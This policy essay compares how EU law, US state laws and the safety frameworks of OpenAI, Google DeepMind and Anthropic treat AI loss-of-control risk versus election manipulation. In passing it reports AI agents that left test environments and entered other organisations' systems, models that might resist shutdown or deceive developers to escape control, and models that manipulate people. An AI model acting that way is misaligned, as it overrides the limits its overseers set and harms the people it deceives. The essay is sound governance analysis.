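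The labelling rules took effect sooner. Systems new to the market have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and older ones had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Developers must label AI-made content with marks that software can detect, and an organisation that publishes a deepfake must say that it is artificial. A less intrusive notice is enough for obvious satire or art. The disclosure duty does not cover private individuals acting outside their work, who post many political fakes, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to obey it. The developers' marks could still help in those cases if they survive editing and platforms check for them.

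Rules on systemic risk apply to a model before anyone misuses it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained full powers to investigate and impose penalties, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

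### Where the EU puts manipulation beside loss of control

Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show in other ways that it complies.

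Signatories must always assess four risks, as a summary from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm is, decides whether the risk is acceptable and adds safeguards until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that companies must also look for other systemic risks, and gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A company therefore cannot leave elections out of its assessment just because nobody has shown that AI has changed a national result.

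The methods for assessing the risks on the list are not equally developed, even though the risks have equal places on it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where companies and the Commission were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios. A dangerous cyberattack is easier to define than the point at which political persuasion becomes harmful.

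The first major use of the Commission's new powers may concern control of AI agents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Investigators can establish from computer logs whether that happened, but they could not establish from logs that a chatbot had changed an election.

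### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Companies began writing their own rules before most governments did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, dates from December 2023. That version tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes its description of the top level of persuasion, a model able to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their interests. No experiment has found persuasion close to that level.

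OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the relevant capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
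- **Net new:** people could not cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

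These measures suit the foreign operations and campaign tools that researchers have found. But the definition of severe harm counts only deaths, injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election could end a country's democracy without immediately reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that parts of the problem need a response from society, but argues that OpenAI still has its own responsibility.

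The omission matters because a risk in a tracked category can stop work on a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards even during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training for about two weeks. OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to computing needs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The framework would not require a similar response to a very persuasive model.

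The April 2025 version was still in use in September 2026, although OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the document. Meanwhile, the EU code had led OpenAI to include manipulation in its documents again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists harmful manipulation alongside loss of control and gives election interference as an example of manipulation. It sets out three levels of capability for loss of control, most of them provisional, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

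That view is reasonable for influence operations, because a single polite political post looks harmless and only the pattern across many accounts reveals the operation. It is less reasonable for a model that campaigns can download and run on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot monitor how they use it.

### Why Google added it

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. They said the level put into practice the company's research on how AI manipulates people. The update also expanded the rules for misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

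Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the manipulation level but calls it exploratory. A model reaches that level if someone could use it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations and severe harm would be likely to result, so a shift of a few points in a survey would not be enough.

Google recommends the same protection against theft for a model at this level as for one that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and much stronger protection for one that could fully automate AI research. It doesn't go further on manipulation because, it argues, the harm would develop more slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Both reasons are plausible for an ordinary campaign but weaker for a false story that appears the day before a vote.

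The framework also treats the two risks differently when Google uses a model internally. Google must judge the remaining risk of manipulation acceptable before it releases a model to outsiders. For misalignment, it must also examine high-risk uses by its own staff, because a misaligned model could do damage before release.

Google can test for manipulation more directly than for loss of control. In research published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) compared material without AI, an AI model told to manipulate people, and a model given a goal without that instruction. It measured behaviour as well as opinions. This design measures separately how well a model manipulates when told to and how often it does so unprompted.

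Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, has no equivalent of Google's manipulation level. It requires stronger safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The October 2024 version acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but said that people did not yet understand the capability well enough to base commitments on it. Anthropic deals with elections mainly through its usage policy, which forbids customers from using Claude to run influence operations or mislead voters. It has also signed the EU code, which requires it to assess manipulation.

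Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less about the evidence than their categories suggest, since all three regard the science of harmful manipulation as immature. Google responded with a provisional threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied on rules about how people may use their products.

### American laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the most advanced models and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

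A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The list does not include deepfakes of candidates, even if one decides an election.

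The law also covers harms far smaller than extinction. Its threshold is fifty deaths, and an incident can qualify even if people regain control within hours. This makes the law usable, because the state can require reports about events that might actually happen without having to prove a chain of steps that ends in human extinction.

New York's RAISE Act, which grew out of Alex Bores's bill, follows much of California's approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires companies to show that their chatbots give voters accurate answers.

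### American laws on fakes and labels

More than half of US states have passed laws on political deepfakes. Some, like Texas, ban certain deepfakes shortly before an election, while others allow them if they are labeled. Most of these laws apply to the person or campaign that makes or spreads the deepfake, not to the company that trained the AI model. They often require proof of intent to deceive voters or harm a candidate.

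These laws restrict political speech, which the US First Amendment protects especially strongly. California's AB 2839 banned many deceptive AI-made election posts in the months around a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes pose real risks, but found that the law restricted too much speech and that the state had milder options, such as encouraging people to answer false posts with true ones.

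The same month, Mendez also rejected AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The two rulings do not invalidate every state's law. A narrow ban on lies about when and where to vote would be easier to defend in court than a ban on deceptive depictions of politicians, and requiring a short label is easier to defend than a ban.

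California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of AI image, video and audio tools to put hidden marks in their output and to offer a free tool for detecting them. These requirements don't depend on whether the content is true. Legislators moved the Act's starting date to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's labelling rules began to apply.

The federal government has threatened state laws of both kinds. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. A broad federal law could remove both the duties to report runaway agents and the duties to label campaign videos, even though the arguments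 for the two are unrelated.

### Who must act, and on what evidence

| | Rules on loss of control and catastrophe | Rules on election harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | A handful of developers | Campaigns, publishers and platforms, as well as developers |
| What brings the rule into play | A model's size or capability, or a dangerous incident | Usually a particular use, a particular piece of content or an intention to deceive |
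| When it applies | Often before release, and sometimes during development | Mostly when someone publishes the content |
| Main legal obstacle in the United States | Federal pre-emption | Free speech and the protection of platforms |
| What it can miss | Small developers and models below the size threshold | Anonymous or foreign operators, and honest mistakes by chatbots |

The table shows that duties apply earlier to the risk with less evidence, the reverse of what one might expect. Developers have duties before anything goes wrong, although nobody has seen an irreversible loss of control. In a case over a political fake, an American prosecutor may need to prove what one person intended, even though researchers have seen thousands of such fakes. This difference is easier to defend when the burdens are compared, because a company that tests its model loses time and money, whereas a citizen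 who faces prosecution for a video may lose the freedom to criticise a politician.

Incident reporting can serve both concerns only if the definition of an incident includes both. Under SB 53, a company must report a model that dangerously deceives its developer to escape control, but not a chatbot that gave thousands of voters the wrong registration deadline. The EU's broader definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover some harm to voters.

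Access for outside assessors has the same limitation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of those subjects is specifically about elections. But assessors with that kind of access could also read the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot before a vote, which would help them catch persuasion aimed at selected users.
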